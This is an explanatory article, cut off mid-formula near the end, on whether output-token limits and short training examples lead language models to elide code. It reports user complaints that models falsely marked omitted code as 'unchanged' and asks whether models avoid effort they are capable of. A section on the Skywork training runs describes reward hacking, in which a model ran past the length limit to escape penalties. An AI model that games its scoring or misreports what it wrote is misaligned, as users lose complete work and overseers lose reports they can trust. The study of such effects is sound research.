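# Do output-token limits teach language models to write placeholder code?

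## What are output limits, and what is placeholder code?

Placeholder code is text that takes the place of working code, most often a comment such as "rest of the method unchanged". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes write it when a user has asked for a complete program. One explanation is that output limits, which cap the length of a response, taught models to compress long code instead of writing it out. These limits are counted in tokens, the units in which models read and write text. A token is often a short word or part of one, and many services in 2023 and 2024 let a model write at most 4,096 tokens in one response.

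Suppose a user pastes in a file of 600 lines, asks for a correction to one function, and asks for the whole file back. The model returns this:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, express=False):
    rate = 9.0 if express else 4.0
    return round(rate * max(weight_kg, 1), 2)

# ... rest of the code unchanged ...
```

The correction may be right, and a programmer knows what the comment means. But anyone who saves this answer over the original file loses nearly all of it. The same request could have ended in four other ways:

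- The model writes all 600 lines, with the one function changed.
- The model starts at the top, and the text breaks off around line 400 because the service stopped it there.
- The model writes the first 300 lines, closes the response at the end of a function, and gives the rest in a second response. *SmartC2Rust* (2024), a paper on translating C programs into the language Rust, mentions this way of getting more code out of a model than one response can hold.
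- The model returns a diff, a listing of the lines to delete and the lines to add, in a fixed form that a program can apply to the original.

A diff leaves out as much code as the placeholder answer does, but a program can rebuild the full file from it.

Truncation occurs when software stops the model at a token limit, whether or not the answer is complete, so a truncated file is missing its end. Elision occurs when the model itself leaves out code that the user asked for, with or without a placeholder comment. The missing code can be from any part of the file, which usually still ends normally. The service's reply also shows which of the two happened. For example, Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, attaches the finish reason "length" to a response that hit a token limit.

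Some placeholder comments refer to code that already exists, as in the example. Others stand for code that nobody has written yet. *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, a post from the makers of the coding tool Aider, shows a method whose entire body is the comment "implement method here". A ChatGPT user described both kinds in the OpenAI forum thread *Prompts to stop abbreviations in code?* and complained that the label "unchanged" was often false, because later answers relied on changes to the omitted code that the model had never written out. The user blamed a decision by OpenAI to save tokens, and another participant called the omissions "a trained behavior", but neither had evidence beyond their own chats.

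Complaints of this sort multiplied in late 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 Turbo. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a startup founder who asked for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template. OpenAI replied that the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* In January 2024, OpenAI announced a revised GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*).

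A model might leave out code because it avoids effort it is capable of, or because it learned the habit from the lengths of its training examples. The cause matters because longer training examples might fix the habit, whereas effort-avoidance would be a reason to doubt the model's work on other tasks too, including ones where nobody would notice a gap.

### Five kinds of limit

People often speak of "the token limit" as if there were one. At least five different limits bear on the length of an answer.

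| Limit | What it bounds | Who sets it | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Tokens in one response | The service that runs the model | Not unless someone also writes it into the input |
| Caller's maximum-tokens setting | Tokens in one response, up to the output cap | The person or program that sends the request | Not unless someone also writes it into the input |
| Context window | Input and output tokens together | The company that builds the model, though a service may offer less | Not as a number |
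| Training length limit | The longest answer a model is shown, or allowed to write, in training | The company that trains the model | Not as a number, though it can affect what the model learns |
| Stated budget | Whatever length the text names | Anyone who writes part of the model's input | Yes |

GPT-4 Turbo has a context window of 128,000 tokens but an output cap of 4,096, about 3 per cent of the window, according to OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-4 Turbo*. The page lists no training length limit. Within weeks of the model's release, Prokopp (2023), in *OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo's 128k token context has a 4k completion limit*, found that long replies broke off in the middle of a sentence or word at 4,096 tokens, although input and output together came to far less than 128,000. Output caps have grown a great deal since 2024.

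The company that runs a model can cap its output, even if another company trained the model. Fireworks AI lets most of the models it runs write until the context window is full, but it limits Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained, to 4,096 tokens, even when a caller asks for more. If the caller doesn't set a limit, the default is about 2,000 tokens, so a file can be cut off at about half the cap.

Callers also lower the limit on purpose, to control cost or to stop a model from running on. On its help page about response length, OpenAI gives a sample request that asks for a summary of about 80 words in the prompt and separately sets a maximum of 120 tokens. The model can plan for 80 words because it reads that figure in the prompt, whereas the 120-token maximum is an instruction to the software around the model. OpenAI does not state on that page whether the model also receives the maximum, and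 it advises anyone who wants a particular length to ask for it in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that tells its model, Claude, how much of its budget remains during a long task. The caller sets a total, and the service inserts a running countdown into the text Claude reads as it works. Claude can then pace itself and finish with a summary of its findings when the budget runs low. Anthropic calls this stated budget a soft hint, which Claude may exceed to finish an action. The hard limit is a separate setting, `max_tokens`, which truncates the response. Anthropic does not say outright that Claude never receives `max_tokens`, but it describes that setting only as a ceiling and the countdown as the signal Claude uses.

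### How much code fits in 4,096 tokens?

A common rule of thumb is that a line of code takes about 10 tokens, so 4,096 tokens is roughly 400 lines. Liang (2024), in *Code to Tokens Conversion*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, gives that figure for Python and different ones for JavaScript and SQL, but doesn't explain how they were derived. *SmartC2Rust* gives a wide range for C. Google's *Long context* implies 20 tokens a line, but it assumes 80-character lines, and most lines of code are shorter.

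Two papers report token and line counts for real code, though neither was designed to measure tokens per line. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) describes a training set of 20,602 short Python files that average 174.6 tokens and 27.2 lines, or 6.4 tokens a line. In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues had a model write tests for thousands of programs from coding competitions, and recorded the number of lines in each program and the number of tokens in the input. Dividing tokens by lines gives 9 to 12.5 tokens a line, depending on the language. This range is probably too high, because the input included instructions as well as the program, and a count of source lines usually skips blank lines and comments.

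| Code | Tokens per line | Lines in 4,096 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, short files | 6.4 | 640 | *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* |
| Python, competition programs | about 12.5 | 330 | Wirdemann and colleagues |
| Java, competition programs | about 9 | 455 | Wirdemann and colleagues |
| C++, competition programs | about 11 | 370 | Wirdemann and colleagues |
| C | 5 to 15 (estimate) | 270 to 820 | *SmartC2Rust* |
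| Python | 10 (estimate) | 410 | Liang |
| JavaScript | 7 (estimate) | 585 | Liang |
| SQL | 11.5 (estimate) | 355 | Liang |
| Lines of 80 characters | 20 (estimate) | 205 | Google |

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also makes some difference. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers and found gaps of roughly 20 to 50 per cent between the extremes on most kinds of text, including Python code. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found almost no difference on code between three recent tokenizers, but GPT-2's, from 2019, did much worse. The two Python figures from counts of real code, 6.4 and about 12.5, differ by a factor of about two, probably mostly because of the code itself and what each paper counted as a line and as input.

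At 10 tokens a line, the 600-line file in the opening example comes to 6,000 tokens, more than GPT-4 Turbo could have returned in one response. At 6.4 tokens a line, it comes to about 3,850 and would just have fitted. Showing that the cap forced a particular omission therefore requires a token count of the actual file. The 50 lines in Matsakis's report would take up only about a quarter of the cap, even at 20 tokens a line.

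### What a limit can and cannot teach

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. When the model writes a special end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as finished, the software stops. Most answers end this way, well short of the maximum length, according to the study notes *Max Length / Max Tokens*. The length of an ordinary answer therefore depends on when the end-of-sequence token becomes likely, which training strongly influences.

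Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an answer, including the end-of-sequence token, more likely after the tokens before it. The model therefore also learns where answers stop.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. An automatic test, another model or people score each answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If answers with placeholder comments score better than the alternatives, the model will write more such answers.

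Unlike both of these methods, ordinary service does not change the model's weights. If two copies of the same model receive the same request, one with an output cap of 4,096 tokens and the other with a cap of 16,384, they assign the same probabilities to the same continuations up to the 4,096th token, because they have the same weights and read the same text. For example, both are equally likely to write "rest of the code unchanged" at token 300. The lower cap can only end the answer at token 4,096, so an output cap applied only in service can cause truncation but cannot teach elision. Fireworks AI's cap on Llama 3.1 405B is an example, since Meta had trained the weights before Fireworks AI ran them.

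An output limit can affect what a model learns only if it applies during training. A company might fine-tune a model only on short examples, or cut off its long answers during reinforcement learning and give them low scores. Either could produce learned budgeting, a trained tendency to keep answers within a certain length whether or not that limit still applies. This tendency would stay in the weights when a service raised its cap. Prokopp's cut-off replies are a small piece of evidence that any such tendency in GPT-4 Turbo had exceptions, because a model that always kept its answers under 4,096 tokens would never have reached the cap.

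The two sorts of limit can still be related. A company may set both to the same number, or it may train a new model on stored answers that its service had truncated. In the second case, the output cap affects the weights, but only through the training data.

A length budget stated in the prompt can lead a model to leave out code even if it was never taught about that particular limit. If a model that follows instructions is told to answer in under 500 tokens and asked for a 600-line file, a placeholder comment is one of the few ways it can comply. The effect should disappear when the stated budget is deleted. A service could cause the same effect by including its output cap in hidden instructions. If a model leaves out code when its input mentions no length and it has plenty of room under the cap, neither a stated budget nor truncation can be the reason. A length limit during training might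 be, but so might the many tutorials and forum answers in the training data where people abbreviated code.

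## Does the length of training examples limit how much a model writes?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model where answers stop, but not necessarily why. If nearly all the example answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, the model could learn to stop when the task is complete or to stop by about 1,000 tokens. Both rules fit the examples because the tasks in them are short. The rules lead to different results only when a user asks for something long, such as a 600-line file. A model that had learned to finish the task would write the whole file, while one that had learned a length would become increasingly likely to stop as it passed the lengths of its training examples.

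Experiments on small networks suggest that learning when to stop makes a network worse at handling sequences longer than its training examples. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained pairs of networks on the same sequences, one with end-of-sequence tokens and one without. In one task, the networks had to close brackets in the right order, in sequences ten times longer than any they had seen. The score depended only on whether a network favoured the correct closing bracket, so errors about where to stop did not affect it. With brackets nested up to six deep, networks trained without the token scored 0.98 and networks trained with it scored 0.68. Newman and colleagues think that having to predict the ending made the networks keep track of their position, which then caused errors at positions they had never reached. The difference was less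 consistent in German-to-English translation.

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained separate English-to-Czech translation models on sentences of different lengths. Models trained on short sentences produced translations of long sentences that were too short. A model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations of the shortest sentences that were up to ten times too long. Variš and Bojar also joined two or three short sentences to make examples of 51 to 60 tokens. A model trained on these handled long sentences about as well as one trained on single long sentences, so the length of the examples mattered apart from their content.

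Those models were trained only on sentences of one length. A large language model, by contrast, is pre-trained on many long documents and whole files of code before fine-tuning starts.

### Eight models that stopped near 2,000 words

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether short fine-tuning examples can still limit how much such a model writes. They first asked eight models for texts of a stated length, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The 48 requests combined eight instructions, four in English and four in Chinese, with six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. On average, no model wrote much more than 2,000 words (or characters, in Chinese), whatever the requested length. As the requested length rose beyond 10,000 words, the models wrote less because they refused more often.

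Output caps do not explain why the models stopped at about 2,000 words. Bai and colleagues set each commercial model's cap to the maximum its service offered and the open models' cap to 32,000 tokens, and they found no truncated answers. In English, 2,000 words is roughly 2,700 tokens. Three of the four commercial models had a cap of 4,096 tokens, so they stopped with about a third of their tokens unused. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, had a cap of 16,384 tokens and stopped at about the same length.

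GPT-4 Turbo, which was released before the complaints of late 2023, was one of the eight. Bai and colleagues also gave a set of 120 writing requests to nine existing models. On the longest requests, which asked for 8,000 words on average, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the least, at 907 words, or about 1,200 tokens. So its short answers were not limited to code, and they ended long before the cap could have cut them off.

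### Removing the long examples

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues started with GLM-4-9B, a base model that had been pre-trained but not yet taught to answer users. They took a set of 180,000 chat examples for fine-tuning and made three smaller sets by removing every example whose answer was longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each smaller set and asked each copy for texts of up to 4,000 words.

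| Longest answer kept in the training data | Share of the examples that remained | Longest answers the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The length of the models' longest answers closely tracked that of the longest training examples. Average answer length also increased, whatever length was requested. Bai and colleagues concluded that the length of the examples a model sees in fine-tuning limits how much it writes, even if it saw far longer texts in pre-training.

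The filters also reduced the amount of training data. The 500-word filter removed 28 per cent of it, about 50,000 examples, and a model might write less simply because it was trained on fewer examples. That does not explain the difference between the other two sets, because raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest answers doubled in length.

A more serious problem is that removing long answers may also change the mix of requests. Long answers in a chat dataset are probably mostly responses to requests for something long, so removing them would take away the model's training in following such requests, as well as its examples of text that ends late. A cleaner experiment would keep the requests and shorten the answers, or remove the same number of short examples at random for comparison. Bai and colleagues report neither. They also ran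 the filter on only one base model and tested it only on prose.

### Adding long examples

If a lack of long training examples causes the limit, adding some should raise it. No available model would write a very long answer in one go, so Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each. GPT-4o then wrote the paragraphs one at a time, with the earlier ones included in its prompt. This produced 6,000 examples, most between 2,000 and 10,000 words long. They mixed these with the 180,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the combined data.

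The longest answers from both models rose to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. On the requests that asked for an average of 8,000 words, the GLM version wrote 7,528 on average. It still wrote short answers when asked for them. Requests for fewer than 500 words asked for 294 on average, and it wrote 326.

Another set of 6,000 long examples did not improve the length score on requests for 4,000 words or more. Bai and colleagues made this set by back-translation, which meant taking texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pre-training data and having a model write an instruction to fit each one. The model trained on this set scored zero, as did the model trained with no added long examples. A zero means that every answer was less than a third of the requested length. Long examples alone are therefore not enough. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and instructions that did not resemble real users'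 requests.

A follow-up, *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the match between the request and the answer matters most. In 71 per cent of the 6,000 GPT-4o examples, the request included no length. In many of the others, the answer was not the requested length. One request for 50,000 words, for example, had an answer of about 16,000. Chen and colleagues removed both kinds, leaving 666 examples. Training on these alone raised the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned for chat, from 48.9 to 70.4 out of 100. Training on all 6,000, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, raised it only to 52.8.

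The model could probably already write long prose before it was trained on the 666 examples, and the examples probably changed when it stopped.

Models also do not simply copy the length of their training examples. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000. After an early stage, one such model's answers grew shorter but better as training continued. By contrast, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on long step-by-step reasoning produced answers that closely matched the dataset in length and tone. Example length influences how much a model writes, but the size of the effect depends on the data and the task.

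### How a limit passes from one model to another

Companies often build training examples by having an existing model answer a collection of requests. If that model's answers never run much past 2,000 words, a new model trained on them has no examples of longer ones to learn from. It may then stop near 2,000 words too, even if its own output cap is far higher. This can happen even if none of the old answers were truncated, as long as the old model tends to stop early. Bai and colleagues offer this as a reason why datasets rarely contain long answers, though they did not trace the limit through the data of any particular pair of models.

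According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models wrote most of the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3. For each of many prompts, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers from its latest model, and a second model picked the best one. Meta repeated this cycle of training and data collection six times. It also set a maximum length for the sampled answers to keep its machines from running out of memory, but the paper does not give the figure. That maximum, or an earlier model's tendency to write short answers, could limit the length of the training examples, and later rounds could then pass the limit on.

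A model can overcome a length limit inherited from its training examples. The 6,000 examples from GPT-4o show one way to do this, since a model can write in pieces what it won't write in a single answer. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, also produced long examples in pieces, but without a stronger model. One copy of a model wrote an answer. A second copy expanded the first half, then used that expansion as a guide to expand the rest, which roughly doubled the length. They trained both copies on the longer answers and repeated the cycle. They built the method into the Qwen2.5 models and report that output rose from 1,000 words to 8,000.

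### Is there similar evidence for code?

Published figures suggest that code examples in fine-tuning are also short. In the Llama 3 data, the final answer in a coding example averaged 374.5 tokens, against 310.4 for all examples. At 10 tokens a line, the average coding answer has about 37 lines of code, or fewer if it includes explanation. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts typical answers in this stage of training at under 2,000 tokens, or about 200 lines, and describes adding long examples to extend the model's output to as many as 8,192 tokens. Some of those examples came from back-translation, which failed in the GLM-4-9B experiment, but the Qwen team put length requirements into the requests and filtered out poor pairs.

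A 600-line file would be far longer than the usual example in either company's data. But the GLM-4-9B experiment varied the longest examples, and an average is a poor guide to their length. No one appears to have published a version of that experiment on code, which would remove long programs from the training data and hold everything else constant.

The first result of the closest test contradicts the idea that the length of training examples sets a ceiling on how much a model writes. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on examples of at most 16,000 tokens, then gave it programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In 60 per cent of its attempts, the model was still reasoning when it filled its context window of 40,960 tokens, which is well over twice the length of its longest training example.

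To stop this, Teknium and colleagues collected the model's own reasoning, cut it at 30,000 tokens, and inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer. In these examples, they trained the model only on that marker and the end-of-sequence token. The share of attempts that hit the length limit fell from 60 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The score on the programming problems rose from 28.6 to 42.5, presumably because the model now reached an answer.

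The two stages may have had different effects because their examples ended for different reasons. In the ordinary examples, reasoning ended at many lengths, usually because the problem was solved, so the model could learn to continue until it had a solution. In the second stage, reasoning broke off at 30,000 tokens whatever it contained, so length was the only reliable sign of when to stop. Teknium and colleagues describe the result as a counting behaviour. It is a clear case of learned budgeting, which they produced deliberately using only imitation.

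How far this applies to long programs is uncertain. A file that a user wants back with one change has a definite end, like a solved problem, whereas an essay on the Roman Empire can end almost anywhere. Short examples might therefore affect code less than they affected the prose in the GLM-4-9B experiment. The Hermes figures also cover the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, not the finished code.

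Another code model did end its answers too early after fine-tuning. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) describes a model trained on 5 million coding examples that tended to produce padding, the filler after the end of an answer, too early. Its developers added a penalty to discourage this. However, Dream-Coder is a diffusion model, which fills in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, so it ends its answers differently from GPT-4 Turbo or Llama.

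Even if a code model had learned to stop at 200 lines, it could just as well return half a file as write placeholder comments. Why it might write the comments is a separate part of the explanation, as is the effect of length limits in reinforcement learning.

### Long output in 2026

The problem persisted in models released after early 2024. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models mostly from 2024 and 2025 by requesting documents of up to 500 sections, with five attempts per request. The documents included stories, diaries and structured material such as a library of numbered Python functions. Every model failed when asked for more than 50 sections. When asked for 100 sections, or about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854. The Llama model that Bai and colleagues had trained on long examples averaged 6,320 words,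 but its output length varied widely between attempts.

The models generally wrote more, and more consistently, on structured tasks. This is some evidence that results from stories overstate the difficulty with code, although a list of independent functions is simpler than a real program.

Some answers stopped early. In others, the model wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one, a pattern that resembles elision in code.

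He and colleagues found that a model's attention to the instructions, measured inside the network, often dropped or became erratic before an answer went wrong. They mention short training examples only as another possible cause of these failures. Their remedy required no further training. While the model was writing, their software blocked the end-of-sequence token until the last section and made the next section's heading more likely when one was due. Qwen2.5-7B's average output rose from 445 words to 15,651. The model could evidently produce far more text than it normally did, though the added headings may have helped as much as the blocked endings.

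Newer models can write far more than 2,000 words in a response. *GVS5H* (August 2026), a study of coding tasks, found that models other than the Qwen3.8 family rarely reached their output caps. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached 128,000 tokens, about 30 times the cap on GPT-4 Turbo. That total includes reasoning, so it does not show how long a program the model would write in full.

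## What does a model learn when its long answers are cut off in training?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own practice answers, so it no longer depends directly on the length of other people's examples. But the training software stops each answer at a maximum number of tokens, and the effect on the model depends on how the software scores unfinished answers.

Developers set these limits mainly to save time. The system in *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and two universities, has a model write 8,192 answers, 16 to each of 512 mathematics problems, before updating the model's weights. A few very long answers can delay the update. Very long answers also often contain gibberish or repeated words. The system stops any answer that reaches 20,480 tokens.

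### Three ways to score a truncated answer

One option is to give cut-off answers a fixed penalty. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment in which a model learned from human preferences to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored each summary, but its score was only valid at the end-of-sequence token. A summary that had not ended after 53 tokens had no valid score, so the software gave it −1. Huang and colleagues note that this also encourages the model to write concisely.

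They suspect that OpenAI did the same, because the original model's summaries always ended in time. However, OpenAI's model had earlier been fine-tuned on example summaries that were just as short, which could also explain it. The size of the penalty for not finishing matters too. In one of their examples, a finished summary scored −3.4, which is worse than that penalty.

Another option is to score a truncated answer as zero. In mathematics, a program usually checks the final answer and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A truncated attempt has no final answer, so it scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound and nearly complete.

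A zero can still count against an answer, because many systems score each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}
$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage, $A_i$, is positive and less likely if it is negative. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, every attempt that scored zero is below average and has a negative advantage. When all 16 are truncated, they have the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

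The remaining option is to exclude truncated answers from the update. According to *DAPO*, penalties add noise because sound reasoning can lose points just for being long. Excluding truncated answers raised the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 30 to 36 per cent.

The same paper also introduces a soft penalty, which grows as an answer approaches the limit:

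$$
R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\
\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\
-1 & \text{if } |y|>L_{\max}
\end{cases}
$$

In this formula, $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, and one of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The system adds this penalty to a score of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5.

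These choices affect how much a model writes. *VL Norm* (2025) compares them on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using the same small model and otherwise the same training. Excluding truncated answers produced the longest answers, and the soft penalty produced the shortest. Neither improved the model's results in that setting.

### Do the shorter answers outlast the limit?

To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to train a model under a low output-token limit and then test it under a much higher one.

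Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THINKPRUNE*, did this with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they give a final answer. One had 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on the answers of its much larger model, R1. They trained it further on 2,470 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. For a question $q$, an answer $Y$ and a limit of $L$ tokens, the reward was:

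$$
R(Y,q;L)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct final answer}\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

They trained the model with $L$ set to 4,000, then tested it on four sets of problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Test | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,560 | 2,709 | 82.9% | 83.8% |
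| AMC | 10,030 | 4,388 | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 11,526 | 5,529 | 44.7% | 46.5% |
| AIME | 15,484 | 8,301 | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| Average | 10,355 | 5,232 | 56.8% | 58.2% |

The shortening persisted, and answers on every test became roughly half as long. This included MATH-500, where many answers would have fitted under the 4,000-token limit anyway. But the model had not learned to stop at 4,000 tokens, since its answers to AIME problems, the hardest for it, still averaged more than twice that length. When Hou and colleagues trained the original model with a 2,000-token limit instead, the average fell only a little further, to 4,650 tokens. Lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000, brought the average down to 3,574.

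The missing ceiling makes sense because a truncated answer contains no end-of-sequence token, so it gives the model no example of ending at 4,000 tokens. In the Hermes 4 training, by contrast, every example ended at 30,000 tokens. The reward only makes attempts that finish in time more likely than those that don't, so the model can learn to write shorter answers without learning where the limit is.

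Two features of the experiment complicate this result. The training prompts also told the model to keep its output within the token limit, so some of the shortening may have come from practice at following a stated budget. Hou and colleagues also chose to report the saved version of the model with the shortest answers, among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on older AIME problems.

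### The same limit without a stated budget

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, removed the first complication. They used DeepSeek's original prompt format, which doesn't mention length, and gave a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

The average answer from the DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights fell 77 per cent, from 10,499 tokens to 2,466. The 7-billion-weight version's average fell from 7,747 to 2,405. Even on AIME, the averages were 3,551 and 3,230 tokens, below the limit in training. Accuracy rose on all five tests for both models. A model can therefore learn to write shorter answers without being given a stated budget.

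The two groups trained the same small model at the same limit, but its AIME answers averaged 8,301 tokens in one case and 3,551 in the other, so the limit alone did not determine their length. The groups used different amounts of data, different rules for choosing a final version and different methods of updating the weights, any of which could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model's answers can end up much shorter than the limit. At the start of training, the model scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems, mostly because every attempt was too long. It could learn little from those problems, so the easier ones had more influence. Later, problems that the model solved on every attempt made up about 40 per cent of each batch. In one run with this imbalance, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When they replaced problems whose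 attempts all scored zero or were all correct, length fell quickly and then rose again as the model learned to use more of the available tokens.

The shortening is stored in the model's weights, as the learned-budgeting explanation requires. In another test, training an 8-billion-weight model from Nvidia at a limit of 6,000 tokens shortened its answers by 55 per cent. Adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled to 70 per cent of their size, to the original model still made it write 46 per cent less.

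### What the models stopped writing

Much of the text that disappeared was repetition and checking. Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases in their small model's answers to MATH-500 problems. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, and phrases that signal checking became slightly rarer. Phrases that signal calculation became slightly more common relative to the answer's length.

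The 7-billion-weight model in *DLER* shortened its wrong answers most. On AIME, its correct answers fell from an average of 245 steps to 108, while its wrong ones fell from 736 to 131. Before training, the model often kept working on problems it would not solve, and shortening those attempts lowered its score by almost nothing.

Some models became less accurate as their answers got shorter. QwQ-32B is a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning. After it was trained at the 4,000-token limit, its answers shrank from 8,763 tokens to 5,300, and its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 83.5 per cent.

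### Finishing more often comes first

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records how a model changes when its long answers are cut off in training. The researchers started with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and set a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, the software cut off about 40 per cent of the answers and scored them zero.

Under that rule, the average score on a problem is the product of two quantities:

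$$
\text{expected reward} = P(\text{the answer finishes}) \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}
$$

A model can raise its average score by finishing more answers or by getting more of its finished answers right. Suppose it finishes 60 per cent of its answers and gets 70 per cent of those right, for an average score of 0.42. If it learns to finish 90 per cent but gets only 60 per cent of them right, the average rises to 0.54. Training would favour this change even though the finished answers are less accurate.

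The model followed this pattern for about the first 100 steps of training. The share of truncated answers dropped sharply, and the overall score rose. Accuracy among finished answers also dropped sharply and only began to recover later. Part of that drop may not be a loss of skill, because the finished answers probably included more attempts at hard problems, which the software would previously have cut off.

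By the end of this stage, with 32,000 tokens available, the model was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as the original, but its answers averaged about 5,400 tokens, down from 12,500.

The effect was reversible in a separate comparison, where He and colleagues trained one copy with a 16,000-token limit throughout and another with an 8,000-token limit until step 540, then 16,000. As soon as the second copy's limit rose, its answers became longer and more accurate. Within about 500 steps it caught up with the first copy, at around 60 per cent on AIME 2024. Starting with the lower limit saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

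The recovery came from further training in which longer answers could again earn points. Raising the output cap only at deployment would not have had this effect.

### What happens if truncated answers do not count?

He and colleagues also tested whether the limit or the zero score made the answers shorter. They trained three copies of the 7-billion-weight model at the 8,000-token limit and changed only how the software treated truncated answers.

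To see the difference, suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which four are correct, four are wrong and eight are truncated. The three middle columns of the table show the advantage each kind of attempt would receive under each treatment. The last column shows what happened in the real experiment.

| Treatment of truncated answers | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Share of answers truncated |
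|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Fell |
| Include them in the average, but do not train on them | +1.7 | −0.6 | 0 | Between the other two |
| Leave them out of both | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Rose |

When the software left truncated answers out of training, the model became more accurate on the answers it finished, but it finished fewer answers and its overall score fell. This is likely because wrong answers were penalized and unfinished ones were not, so the model could avoid a penalty on difficult problems by running past the limit. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

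This is the strongest evidence that the scoring matters more than the limit. All three copies had the same limit, but only the copy whose answers scored zero for running over became much more concise. A length limit in training therefore does not necessarily teach a model to write less, and we can't tell what a particular limit taught without knowing how the developer scored the answers that reached it.

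With 32,000 tokens available, all three copies were equally accurate. So excluding truncated answers brought no lasting gain here, although it had helped in *DAPO*, where the training limit was more than twice as high.

### A coding agent with half credit for unfinished runs

The experiments so far concern mathematics. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a coding agent, a model that reads and edits a software project's files through a series of commands. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and trained it on about 1,500 artificial programming tasks. After each attempt, software ran tests on the project.

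An agent can solve a task even if the software stops it at a limit, because its edits are already saved. A run counts as truncated if it reaches the limit on context length, time, number of turns or tokens in one turn. A truncated run receives 0.5 if the tests pass. Any run that fails the tests receives zero, whether or not it was truncated.

Runs that finish and pass can also lose points for length. If $N$ is the number of tokens an agent may use for free, a successful run of $n$ tokens receives 1 up to that number, and beyond it:

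$$
R = 1-\alpha\ln(n/N)
$$

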